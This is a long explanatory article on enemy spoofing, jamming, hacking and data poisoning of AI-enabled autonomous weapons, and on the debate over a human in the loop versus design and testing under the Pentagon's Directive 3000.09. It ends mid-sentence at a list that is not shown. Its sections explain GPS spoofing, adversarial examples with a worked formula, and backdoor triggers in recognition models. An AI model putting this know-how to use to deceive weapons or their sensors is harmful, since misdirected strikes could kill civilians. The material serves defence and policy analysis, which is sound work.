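# Fear of enemy spoofing, hacking and data poisoning as a reason militaries limit AI autonomy

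## How an enemy can deceive or take over an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Armed forces have had a few such weapons for decades. Since 1980, the US Navy has used the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends ships against incoming missiles and has an automatic mode. Israel's Harpy drone has hunted enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s. Newer designs rely on artificial intelligence (AI), mostly machine-learning models that engineers train on large sets of examples to pick out vehicles, aircraft or people in camera images.

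An enemy has good reason to interfere with an autonomous weapon, and military officers often cite this as a reason to keep a person in charge of the decision to attack. Others draw the opposite conclusion, because the enemy can also cut the radio link that person uses to control the weapon.

Suppose a crew launches a small attack drone at a tank 30 kilometres away. The drone navigates most of the way by satellite, sends video back by radio, and carries a recognition model that marks vehicles in the video. Near the end, either a person or a program decides which vehicle to hit and when to dive. An enemy can interfere with each of these steps, and can also interfere months earlier, while engineers are building the model. How much harm this does depends on which decisions the crew has left to the drone.

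### Who decides what

Writers on the subject classify human control by a person's place in the "loop" of finding a target, deciding whether to strike, and striking. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each engagement before the weapon acts. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody can step in once the weapon is active.

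The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected, from operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which pick their own targets but let the operator halt them. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security article, Noah Tan roughly equates semi-autonomous weapons with having a human in the loop and operator-supervised ones with having a human on the loop.

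Delegation, the handing of a function from a person to a machine, happens piece by piece. Four functions matter for the drone:

| Function | What the machine does once it has the function | Does the weapon stay semi-autonomous? |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Works out its position and steers | Yes |
| Tracking | Keeps camera and course on a moving object | Yes |
| Target choice | Picks the object to attack | No |
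| Firing | Times the shot, the dive or the detonation | Yes, if a person chose the target |

A drone that times its own dive can still count as semi-autonomous if a person chose the tank it attacks. The operator may also choose a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of a certain model. Tan describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and the definition of semi-autonomous leaves it unclear whether the drones may then search for them one by one.

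Whether a weapon is labelled as having a human in, on or out of the loop also depends on how people use it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Brian Cox, who observes that one system can work in any of these three ways, as the operator prefers. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target, so users gave the drone less autonomy than its hardware allowed.

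In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Michael Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, argues for dropping the "loop" vocabulary for autonomous weapons. He says it implies continuous supervision that even conventional weapons lack. He imagines an air-to-air missile with an AI seeker. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then finds its target with nobody able to overrule it, so all the human judgment comes before launch.

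Jamming cannot undo a decision that a person made before launch. But the person making that decision cannot account for deception the weapon meets on the way, and needs a working link to the weapon to correct for it.

### The satellite signal

The drone has to know where it is, which it can work out using GPS, the American satellite navigation system, or a counterpart such as Europe's Galileo. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time of transmission. The receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. It needs signals from four satellites to calculate its three coordinates and correct the error of its own cheap clock. Light travels 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so anyone who can shift a signal's apparent arrival time by that much changes the measured distance by 300 metres.

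GPS signals are very faint when they reach the ground. *Proliferation of GPS/GNSS Jammer Devices*, a set of slides on the website of the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, calculates their strength. A satellite's 50-watt transmitter, about as powerful as a light bulb, covers 38 per cent of the Earth's surface, or some 194 million square kilometres, so each square metre gets about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ watts. A small antenna collects roughly 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ watts of that, and the minimum that GPS specifies is 11 times lower. The Royal Academy of Engineering gives a similar minimum of 10⁻¹⁶ watts, which is a hundredth of the background noise in the receiver, according to the lecture slides *Cyber Security of GPS*.

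A receiver can detect such a weak signal only because each satellite repeats a fixed, random-looking sequence of ones and zeros that the receiver already has a copy of. The receiver slides its copy along the incoming noise until the two line up, and many small matches then add up to a total that stands out. This raises the signal relative to the noise by a factor of about 20,000 for the civilian GPS code and about 200,000 for the military one. A one-watt transmitter a kilometre from the drone, with nothing in between, delivers about 8 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre. That is some 300,000 times what the satellite delivers, which is more than either code can make up for.

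Jamming is the crudest way to use that advantage. The enemy broadcasts noise, and the receiver loses the satellite signals the drone needs to work out its position. In spoofing, the enemy sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as real, so the drone calculates the wrong position. The loss of signal from jamming is obvious, so the drone's software or its operator can respond, whereas a successfully spoofed receiver appears to be working normally.

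Civilian satellite navigation signals can be imitated because their design is public (Tibaldo, Sathaye and colleagues, *GNSS-WASP*, 2025). *GPS Spoofing on UAV*, a 2023 survey by Restivo, Dodson and colleagues, describes how a drone's receiver calculates its position from false signals that are stronger than the real ones, so the computed position moves away from the true one. If it moves 500 metres east, the autopilot compensates by flying 500 metres west, which lets the enemy steer the aircraft without touching its software. An attacker may also add noise to drown out the genuine signals and keep the receiver from finding them again.

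Encrypted military codes make forgery much harder, but they do not rule out deception. Tibaldo and colleagues point out that authenticating the message inside a signal is generally not enough, because position depends on when the signal arrives and an attacker can delay genuine signals. Rebroadcasting a real signal from the wrong place, which engineers call meaconing, requires no forgery.

A drone can also check its satellite position against other evidence. Accelerometers and gyroscopes measure its motion directly, and a camera can estimate speed from the ground passing below. If the satellite signals indicate a turn to the east but the motion sensors register none, something is wrong. Motion sensors drift, however, so they are reliable only over short stretches. Restivo and colleagues say that the checks that are cheapest to install, because the hardware is already aboard, also tend to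 be the easiest to get around. Tibaldo and colleagues designed their own attack to pass several of them.

A drone that detects spoofing still needs a way to respond. One of the most common safeguards is to hover until authentic signals return, and in the simplest version the drone waits for ground control to tell it to continue. But a drone hovering over a battlefield is a target, and an enemy that is spoofing satellite signals may well be jamming the link to ground control too.

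### The link to the operator

The radio link carries video from the drone to the crew and commands back. The defender's jammer is usually closer to the drone than the operator is. As the drone nears the tank, it may be 30 kilometres from its operator and one kilometre from a jammer. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so at equal transmitter power the jamming reaches the drone 900 times more strongly than the commands do. Directional antennas, relay aircraft and rapid changes of frequency all reduce the jammer's advantage, but they add some weight and expense.

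Engineers call it "lost link" when a drone can no longer reach its operator, and its designers must decide beforehand what it does then. It can turn back, circle, crash itself, or carry on. If an enemy jams the link, a weapon that needs a crew's approval for each strike can't attack. But a weapon that the crew only supervises, with a human "on the loop", goes on choosing targets unless somebody has programmed it to stop, so jamming can leave the human "out of the loop".

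Several weapons already use onboard software to keep working after they lose contact with the operator. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could still pursue a target the operator had selected. This is called terminal guidance, which steers a weapon over the last stretch to a target already chosen. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian airfields, operators selected the target groups on their screens and the drones could adjust their flight after losing the signal. Russia's V2U can reportedly find, select and attack a target with no operator involved. Tan, who describes these cases in Just Security, relies on Ukrainian intelligence for the V2U's abilities, so that account comes from Russia's enemy.

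An intruder who can forge valid commands or break into the control station can take over a drone and send it elsewhere or stop it from attacking. Strong encryption makes commands hard to forge but does nothing against jamming, so cutting a link is usually much easier than taking it over. An intruder might also order an attack through the channel that lets an operator call one off. A weapon that accepts no commands after launch avoids this risk, but its owner can't redirect it or call off the attack either.

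### The camera and the recognition model

Close to the target, the camera matters more than satellite navigation. A digital picture is a long list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. The recognition model multiplies these numbers by weights set during training, combines the results through many layers, and produces a score for each label, such as "tank", "truck" or "bus".

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose so that the model misreads it. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks that the US standards institute NIST publishes, class this as evasion, an attack on a finished model in use. The best-known formula comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. In slightly simplified notation it reads:

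x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

- x is the original picture, x′ the altered one, and y the correct label.
- L is the loss, a number for how wrong the model's output is on x when the right answer is y. Training consists of making it small.
- ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. For each pixel it gives the rate at which the loss rises as the pixel gets brighter.
- sign keeps only the direction: +1 where brightening the pixel raises the loss, −1 where darkening it does.
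- ε (epsilon) is the size of the step, the most that any pixel may change.

The recipe is to push every pixel by the same small amount, each in whichever direction makes the model more wrong. A made-up model with four pixels shows the effect. It multiplies each brightness by a weight, adds the results, and labels the picture "tank" if the total is above zero. Here ε is 0.1:

| | Weight | Original brightness | Altered brightness |
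|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Pixel 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Pixel 3 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Pixel 4 | −2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Total | | 0.5 ("tank") | −0.3 ("not a tank") |

A change of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 is easy to notice, but with more pixels, a smaller change to each one can shift the total just as far. Goodfellow and colleagues show that in a model this simple, the total shifts by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. In the table that is 0.1 × 2 × 4 = 0.8. In a picture of 10,000 pixels with an average weight of 0.01, the same shift requires an ε of only 0.008, about two steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. Random noise of the same strength would have little effect, because the pushes up and down mostly cancel. If the weights are all of similar size, noise typically shifts the total by around 0.008, a hundredth as much as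 the deliberate pattern does.

Real networks are far more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like this simple sum for the method to work, and their experiments supported this. With ε at 0.007, they changed the label that GoogLeNet, a leading image network of the time, gave to a photograph. With a much larger ε of 0.25, another network mislabelled 89.4 per cent of the altered pictures of handwritten digits, at an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. The confidence figure should worry a weapon designer more than the error rate, because a rule that the drone may strike only when the model's score is very high would not have filtered out these errors.

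Training the network on adversarial examples cut its error rate on them to 17.9 per cent, though it still assigned high confidence to its remaining mistakes. Those experiments are small and old, but Vassilev and colleagues wrote in 2025 that building models that both resist evasion and stay accurate was still an open problem.

This kind of attack is harder in the field than in a laboratory. The attack formula uses the model's gradient, so the enemy needs the model or something close to it. A captured drone might provide one. Otherwise, the enemy can train a substitute and design the attack against that, since inputs that fool one model often fool another. The enemy also cannot alter the pixels inside the drone's camera, so it has to change the tank itself, using paint or a covering that keeps working as distance, angle and light change.

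Cruder tricks may work just as well. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain, and found that 100 were adversarial. The criminals had cropped, masked or blurred their images, without using gradients. The military equivalents are nets, smoke and dummy tanks.

A human check could catch a subtle adversarial pattern that fools the model, because a person looking at the same picture still recognises a tank, but it wouldn't help against a good dummy tank, which fools the person too.

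### Poisoned data, backdoors and the supply chain

An enemy can also attack an autonomous weapon long before launch, by tampering with the pictures that engineers use to train its recognition model. The model's performance depends on these pictures, which may come from the open internet, contractors or the battlefield. Data poisoning means planting corrupted examples among them to change what the model learns. The attacker might attach wrong labels, or add correctly labelled pictures with small alterations. Clumsy poisoning makes the model worse at everything, so its developers will usually notice when they measure its accuracy. Targeted poisoning causes errors only in a few chosen cases, and Vassilev and colleagues call it notoriously hard to defend against.

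A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. In the first published case for image models, in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some of the training pictures and changed their labels. The trained model then gave the false label to any picture that contained the patch. For the drone, the trigger could be a marking on a tank's turret that makes the model classify the tank as a truck. Tests on ordinary pictures of tanks would not reveal the backdoor, because none of them contains the marking. However, the attacker would need access to both the training data and, later, the scene in front of the camera.

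Defenders can look for backdoors, for example by trying to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model. Most of these methods assume that the trigger is a fixed pattern in a fixed place. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a finding that, without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor cannot be distinguished from natural features of the data.

Supply-chain compromise is tampering with hardware, software, models or data before the military receives them. A supplier, or a spy at the supplier, could alter a model's weights directly or hide extra circuitry in a chip. Many developers start from a model someone else trained and adjust it with their own data. Researchers have built backdoors that survive some forms of this adjustment, even when the new data is clean. The U.S. Department of Defense lists supply-chain infiltration among the causes of weapon failure, along with jamming, spoofing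 and decoys.

Such an attack is slow and uncertain, and it may fail if the developers retrain the model. If it works, though, it requires no transmitter near the front and affects every drone that carries the same model, whereas a jammer affects only the drones within its range.

### The decision to fire

Suppose the crew has delegated all four functions. The drone then dives if the label is "tank", the score is above a threshold, the position is inside the permitted area, and the time limit has not run out. An enemy may have altered any of these inputs, so the software that checks them can work perfectly and still produce the wrong strike. Spoofing the drone's position shifts the permitted area on the ground, and a two-kilometre error could put a village inside it. If the drone misreads a picture, it can miss a tank, and the attacker loses a drone, or it can mistake a bus for a tank and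 kill the passengers.

A person who must approve the drone's dive can look at the video and refuse, but this helps only if the person notices the error and the refusal reaches the drone. Horowitz concluded that the war in Ukraine had shown AI-enabled weapons to be necessary because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones. Tan counts hacking among the weaknesses that autonomous systems still have, and describes the Pentagon's insistence on human judgment as a response to such risks. The threat of enemy interference can thus be used to argue either for keeping a human in control or for building a weapon that needs no link to one.

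## The view that enemy deception requires a human in the loop

Officers and defence researchers make the case for keeping a person in charge mostly in professional journals written for other officers. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Nick Starck, David Bierbrauer and Paul Maxwell of the US Army Cyber Institute, also at West Point, illustrate it with a hypothetical model that learns to recognise enemy armoured vehicles. The enemy knows that American analysts are collecting pictures of its vehicles, so it paints a red star on any vehicle they are likely to photograph, and the model learns that enemy armour has red stars. When war comes, the enemy sends out its tanks without stars and paints stars on civilian vehicles, so that the Americans mistake those vehicles for combatants.

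A soldier looking at the same scene would see tanks without stars and buses with stars. Starck and colleagues conclude that "a human must remain in the loop" in any use of AI.

Other writers reach similar conclusions but differ on how much control the person needs. In a December 2025 article for The Forge, a site run by Australia's Department of Defence, Shaza Arif calls a human in the loop one of the primary remedies. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Whitty of the US Marine Corps insists on one for decisions to fire in *The Battle with Data* (2022). In a 2022 chapter for NATO's air power centre, the mathematician Elie Alhajjar would accept a human in or on the loop. In *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning* (2019), Waltzman and Szayna, who both worked at the American research organisation RAND, suggest giving an operator a continuous view of the system and a manual override, which amounts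 to a human on the loop.

This is a fairly small group. Alhajjar also worked at the Army Cyber Institute, and in 2021 published a paper with Maxwell on attacks of this kind.

### The premises

None of these writers sets the argument out formally, but it needs four premises:

1. An enemy can fool a model with tricks that would not fool a person.
2. The enemy will try.
3. A person who checks the model's output will notice the error and stop the attack.
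4. The check costs less, in time and missed targets, than the errors it prevents.

The writers argue for some of these and take others for granted:

| | Some tricks fool only models | The enemy will try | A person will notice | The delay is affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starck and colleagues | Argument | Argument that it could | Assumption | Not discussed |
| Arif | Assumption | Assumption | Assumption, with doubts about surveillance | Doubt |
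| Whitty | Argument | Assumption | Assumption | Indirect answer |
| Alhajjar | Argument | Argument | Assumption | Not discussed |
| Waltzman and Szayna | Argument | Argument | Assumption, with safeguards | Not discussed |

Plenty of evidence shows that some tricks fool only models. Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda so that a network labelled it a gibbon, though people could see no change. Whitty cites a vision system that misread a stop sign with stickers on it, and says a human would have ignored the stickers. According to Alhajjar, game-playing programs that beat every human can fail after a small rule change that would not trouble a human player.

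A model can make errors without a clever attack. Waltzman and Szayna mention an experiment in which rotating a revolver in a scene led a vision system to label it a mousetrap. They attribute this to a basic problem in machine learning, that engineers know what they meant to teach a model but can't be sure what it learned. That makes it hard to list a model's weaknesses in advance, which is one reason to want a person there who can catch errors nobody predicted.

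Alhajjar gives the best argument that an enemy will try to deceive a military AI. Patterns that fool a classifier should be rare in civilian life, because they look like random noise but have to be designed. In war, the enemy has the time and the motive to design them. Armies also most want to send robots where soldiers would be in the most danger, which is where the enemy has the most control over what a camera sees. Waltzman and Szayna argue from experience with computer networks, citing a 2019 US Navy review that singled out China and Russia for their cyber attacks.

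Major Brian Strom of the US Marine Corps considers deception from the attacker's side in his master's thesis, *Negative, suppression is VOID* (2021). Marines learn to pin an enemy down with suppressing fire, but a machine feels no fear and will not take cover, so Strom asks how Marines could deceive it instead.

Strom tested two simple classifiers on computer-generated points that fell into two clusters. One of them, linear discriminant analysis, draws a straight line between the clusters and labels each new point by the side it lands on. An attacker can make it mislabel a chosen point in two ways:

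- Move the point itself across the line. This is an adversarial example.
- Move one of the training points until the line shifts and leaves the chosen point on the wrong side. This is data poisoning.

On average over 10,000 trials, the poisoned training point had to move 164.9 times as far as the adversarial example did. Poisoning also did more general damage, cutting the classifier's accuracy to 77.5 per cent of its earlier level. Against the other classifier, a support vector machine, Strom's attacks worked only some of the time.

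These numbers are weak evidence about real weapons. Each point had only two coordinates, while even a small picture has thousands of pixels, and Strom gave the attacker full knowledge of the model and its training data. Even then, small approximations in the calculations disrupted the attacks. The thesis is more relevant here for its advice that the US military develop such deceptions for use against enemy machines. Other armed forces have the same reason to develop them against American ones. However, Strom wants the Pentagon to put robustness first when it buys AI, and does not recommend a human check.

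### Whether a person would notice

The argument depends mainly on the claim that a person will catch the error, which is also its least supported claim. Alhajjar writes that in a human-machine team "people can recognize an adversarial attack" and guide the system back to proper behaviour, but cites no evidence. Starck and colleagues offer none either.

The claim is plausible for the red stars, but several of the writers' other examples would fool people too. Starck and colleagues imagine an enemy that repaints its tanks in woodland camouflage because the American model trained on desert camouflage, but woodland camouflage is designed to hide tanks from people. They also compare data poisoning to Operation Quicksilver, in which the Allies fooled human analysts on the German side before the Normandy landings by inventing an army under General Patton.

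Waltzman and Szayna open with a story about an American tank brigade whose vision system mistakes grenade flashes for cannon fire. The crews shoot at their own side, and six soldiers die. Waltzman and Szayna add that the story is based on a real event, in which the tanks had no such system and people made the mistake.

Strom observes that military deception usually relies on large, visible changes, such as face paint or a tank covered in foliage. Strom left it to future research whether these changes fool cameras and people equally. The answer is important to the argument for a human in the loop, because a human check doesn't help against a deception that fools both, as a good dummy tank does.

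Checking the training data is harder than checking a target. Starck and colleagues want trained people in the loop throughout a system's life, but they also say the model needs too many pictures for analysts to verify them all. More analysts might not solve the problem. Strom describes "clean-label" poisoning, in which each corrupted picture looks normal and carries the correct label, so an inspector would have no reason to remove it.

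Starck and colleagues also cover two attacks that a person approving strikes could not prevent. An enemy can send different vehicles past a sensor, watch which ones provoke a reaction, and work out what the model treats as a threat. It can also query a model to find out whether a secret image was in the training data, and so learn that the Americans have photographed a new weapon. They recommend countering these attacks by keeping strict track of equipment and limiting who can see the model's output. Their conclusion that every use of AI needs a human in the loop therefore goes further than the remedies they list.

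Some of the doubt comes from inside the Army. Michael Hay, a research psychologist at Fort Leavenworth, warns in another article for the Modern War Institute that tired and overloaded soldiers will tend to accept a machine's confident answer without questioning it. Commanders also have a selfish reason to defer to it. If they follow the machine and are wrong, they can say they used the most advanced tool available, but if they trust their own judgment and are wrong, they may look reckless. Hay says nobody yet knows how strong this tendency will be in Army units under combat stress. He still wants people to make the decisions, but he wants units to practise with wrong or manipulated AI output, much as they practise with map and compass in case GPS fails.

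Waltzman and Szayna anticipate part of this problem. They would require operators to observe or interact with the system periodically, so that long stretches of correct output don't make them complacent.

### The cost in speed

Armed forces want AI largely because it lets them act faster than the enemy, and waiting for a person slows them down. Decision-support systems recommend targets or actions to a person who decides. Arif concedes that these systems are useful only if commanders can exploit their speed, and that putting a human back in the loop may remove that advantage.

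Arif never argues that the delay is worth it. He turns instead to other protections, such as war games that include attacks on AI, and different kinds of sensors that work independently, so that an attack on one doesn't disable the whole system. These measures are sensible, but they are as much alternatives to the human check as support for it.

Whitty has a better answer: ration human attention. He sorts military tasks by how serious the consequences of an action are and by how much the task depends on human factors such as morale and political aims. He would require a human in the loop for choosing and prioritising targets, but only a human on the loop for matching weapons to targets, which he rates as less consequential. AI should only inform the commander's own decision. This saves time on routine work but doesn't help when a high-stakes decision is also urgent. A ship's crew facing an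 incoming missile, for example, may not have time to approve each burst from the Phalanx gun.

Starck and colleagues allow no exceptions in their conclusion, but when they discuss tricks against a model in operation, they recommend a human in the loop "where possible". A Georgetown University paper quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine similarly recommends human oversight "when possible". A commander can't tell from either phrase which weapons are too fast for a human check, or what should protect those weapons.

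None of these writers estimates how often an enemy would succeed, how often a person would notice, or how many targets would escape during the check, though the case for human review depends on all three. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 strikes and the enemy has corrupted 20 of them. A reviewer catches 10 of the corrupted strikes, but the delay lets 50 genuine targets escape. The review is well worth the delay if the 10 strikes would have hit buses full of civilians, but not if they would have hit plywood decoys while the 50 targets went on to shell a town.

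Waltzman and Szayna suggest giving an operator only an override. This avoids the delay of waiting for the operator's approval, but the operator then has to spot any deception before the weapon fires.

An enemy might also gain just by making people suspicious. Lieutenant General Mary O'Brien, then the US Air Force's deputy chief of staff for intelligence and cyber, told a conference that if an adversary could inject uncertainty into any part of the process, "we're kind of dead in the water". A crew that no longer trusts its data has to recheck all of it by hand, even if the enemy has corrupted very little. O'Brien's priority was to defend the algorithms and the training data.

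### What officers say in surveys

Most people who make this argument specialize in computing or cyber security. Surveys of the wider officer corps give little sign that deception is what makes officers wary of military AI, though few of them included direct questions about it.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, reports a survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine scenarios about a large war against a peer adversary, in which the US Army used a new AI technology, and rated how far they trusted it. The scenarios varied nine features at random:

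- the platform, the mission, the precision and the degree of autonomy
- the number of civilians killed and of soldiers saved
- the contribution to the mission, the regulation, and which other countries used the technology

The features varied independently, so Lushenko could estimate each one's effect separately. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.68 when a person shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had a much larger effect, lowering trust by 0.31 in the deadliest scenarios compared with those in which at most two civilians died. Greater precision and international regulation both raised trust.

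The survey did not include enemy interference among its nine features, so it can't show how much interference would have mattered. The closest feature was whether adversaries had adopted the same technology, and that made no clear difference. One officer commented, though, that if China had the technology, it might also have counters that could compromise it.

The sample was small, with nearly 100 usable responses, and Lushenko warns in Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* that it does not represent the US military. Lushenko (2023) also pointed out in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers may support the use of AI weapons they don't trust.

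Australian officer cadets had similar priorities. Galliott and Wyatt (2020) asked roughly 800 of them to rate 13 risks of serving alongside autonomous systems. Over 86 per cent rated targeting accuracy as important, 83 per cent safety, 75.5 per cent the loss of human control, and 59.4 per cent accountability. An enemy taking over a weapon would cause a loss of human control, but Galliott and Wyatt interpret that concern as a fear of machines going rogue, and they report no figure for hacking.

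Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, gave 88 people, mostly American soldiers, a free-text questionnaire about lethal autonomous weapons, which allowed them to raise hacking without a prompt. The researchers summarize the perceived weaknesses as unreliability, malfunctions, weather, battery life, network connectivity and a lack of flexibility when something unexpected happens. They do not list hacking or deception, though worries about connectivity could include jamming. Respondents did want an emergency stop, to prevent friendly fire and harm to bystanders.

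For *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen surveyed 134 officers on Finland's General Staff course in 2023 and 2025. Many insisted on human involvement, citing ethics, legal responsibility and the need to understand how the AI reached its results. They usually mentioned the enemy as a reason to use more AI. By autumn 2025, most thought their forces should use AI as widely as possible, because limiting it to routine tasks would only give the advantage to an adversary.

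## The view that deception is a matter for design and testing

The U.S. Department of Defense expects enemies to jam, spoof and hack its weapons. Its policy is to design weapons to withstand such interference and to test whether they do. The department has not banned autonomous weapons in response to this threat, and it does not require a person to approve each strike.

The Pentagon first set out this policy in 2012 in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, and revised it in January 2023. Horowitz, who then directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". He called the revision "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. Kahn (2023) agreed in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* that it mostly clarified the existing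 policy. However, several of the changes concern enemy interference.

### Enemy action as a cause of failure

Under both versions, a weapon fails when it loses an intended function or cannot perform as designed. The Department of Defense's list of possible causes barely changed between 2012 and 2023. It includes ordinary problems such as human error, malfunctions, coding mistakes and poor communications, as well as enemy actions such as cyber attacks, infiltration of the industrial supply chain, jamming, spoofing, decoys and other countermeasures.

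Because the department lists jamming alongside coding mistakes as a possible cause of failure, it handles both in the same way. Its engineers have to reduce the probability of a failure and the harm it could do. The list also includes human error, so under this policy a human check can cause failures as well as prevent them.

In 2023 the department explained that to minimize failures, engineers must reduce the risk of unintended engagements to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. The department says it isn't asking for the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets", for example by never launching a drone so that it can't be spoofed into a strike. It gives no figure for an acceptable level, so two officials could disagree about whether a weapon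 passed the same test.

The revision also lowered the standard of proof. In 2012 the Department of Defense wrote that testing and training would "ensure" that weapons work as expected, while the 2023 version says they will provide "sufficient confidence". The new wording is more realistic, because no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave against an enemy trying to fool it. But it leaves more to the judgment of the officials who approve the weapon.

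### Security

Both versions require anti-tamper mechanisms, which make it harder for someone who captures a weapon to open it, alter it or copy its recognition model. They also require protection against intruders, which the department called "information assurance" in 2012 and "cybersecurity" in 2023. These protections should be proportionate to the harm an attack could cause.

In 2012 the Department of Defense was concerned about "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". That describes a hacker who steers a drone, but it doesn't really fit a spoofer who feeds the drone a false position or an enemy who paints a red star on a bus, because neither controls the weapon. In 2023 the department changed the wording to unauthorized parties "interfering with the operation of the system", which covers such attacks better. The practical difference may be small, since spoofing and decoys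 were already on the list of failure causes.

The biggest addition concerns artificial intelligence, which the 2012 version does not mention. The armed services must now design AI-enabled weapons to be resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing". Vassilev and colleagues still called such resilience an open problem two years later. A weapon can therefore meet the requirement only to a degree, and officials have to decide how much resilience is enough.

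### Testing against an enemy who adapts

Both versions call for tests of how a weapon performs against "adaptive adversaries", meaning enemies who change their methods when they see how the weapon behaves. A fixed set of test pictures can't show this, so the testers need a team that plays the enemy, tries to fool the weapon, and tries again after the engineers fix the first problem.

In 2023 the Department of Defense specified that these adversaries take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers therefore have to include countermeasures but can leave out those that no enemy could carry out in the field. Strom's laboratory attacker, who knew everything about the model and its training data, might not count as realistic unless the enemy has stolen both.

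Testing of this kind takes a lot of work, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a dummy tank fools a drone in a fraction p of encounters, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that the drone gets through n trials without a mistake is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the drone has a 1 in 100 chance of making a mistake in each trial, it has a 37 per cent chance of passing 100 trials without one, so testers would learn little from a perfect score. They need 299 trials to bring that chance below 5 per cent. For the same assurance with each of five kinds of decoy in each of four kinds of weather, they need 5,980 trials. If engineers then update the model, the old results may no longer apply.

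The department wants testers to use automated tools such as simulation wherever feasible, which makes it practical to run thousands of trials. But a simulation contains only the tricks that somebody thought to include. If nobody on the test team thinks of painting red stars on buses, the weapon can pass every trial and still fail in war.

Since 2023, the department has required tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's AI on new data, so that they can respond quickly to surprises. If an enemy starts painting red stars on its vehicles, the engineers collect pictures of them and retrain the model. This is a sensible response to an adversary that adapts, but it also gives the enemy another chance to poison the data, because the new pictures come from places where the enemy can choose what the cameras record. Once a weapon is in use, the armed services must also watch for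 changes in its surroundings and input data, and retest it if necessary.

### What a weapon may do after it loses its link

The 2012 version bars semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting and engaging targets that an authorized person has not already selected if communications degrade or fail. For example, if an enemy jammed the link to a drone after its crew had chosen a tank, the drone could continue towards that tank but would not be allowed to select another if the tank had gone.

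The Department of Defense dropped that sentence in 2023, but other clauses preserve much of its effect. A semi-autonomous weapon is still defined as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. It can skip the most senior level of approval only if it has no mode intended to work autonomously. A drone that starts choosing its own targets when it loses its link has such a mode, so it needs that approval. The older rules also sent weapons outside the exempt categories to senior officials for approval. Neither version forbids the United States to build a drone that chooses its own targets once an enemy has jammed it.

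Another rule, which also covers autonomous weapons, requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time its commander intended and, since 2023, within the intended area. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further instructions, and if the link is down it can only stop. A weapon that loses the link doesn't have to stop if it can still finish within these limits.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

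The central requirement in both versions is that a weapon's design must let the people in charge of it exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither version requires a human in the loop, or even on the loop.

The phrase has no formal definition. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations described it as deliberately vague, because the right level changes with the circumstances. According to Just Security, the level depends on factors such as what the weapon does, how much time there is to act, where the weapon operates and how it might fail. The phrase doesn't require constant control of the weapon, so a commander can exercise judgment before launch by deciding what the weapon may attack, where, and for how long.

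A commander should consider enemy deception among other factors. If the enemy uses many dummy tanks, the commander might shorten a drone's time limit, reduce the area it may search, or have an operator approve each dive. In a stretch of sea where only warships sail, the commander might let the weapon choose its own targets. Starck and colleagues would not allow that, because they want a human in the loop for every use of AI.

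For weapons that use AI, the Department of Defense comes close to requiring a human on the loop. Its ethical principles, which the 2023 version incorporates, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. But the department doesn't require anyone to be watching when this happens, or the communications link to survive jamming.

The directive also has a gap that an enemy could use. It covers only weapons, which probably leaves out much of the decision-support software that recommends targets to commanders. An enemy could poison such software so that it marks a bus depot as a tank park. If an operator accepted the recommendation and sent a drone, the drone would hit the target the operator selected. It would count as semi-autonomous and might have passed all its own tests. Just Security points out that it is unclear where AI agents that plan operations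 and propose courses of action would fall under the policy.

### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

An autonomous weapon that doesn't fall into an exempt category needs approval from senior Pentagon officials twice, before formal development begins and again before the military fields it. The rules changed somewhat in 2023:

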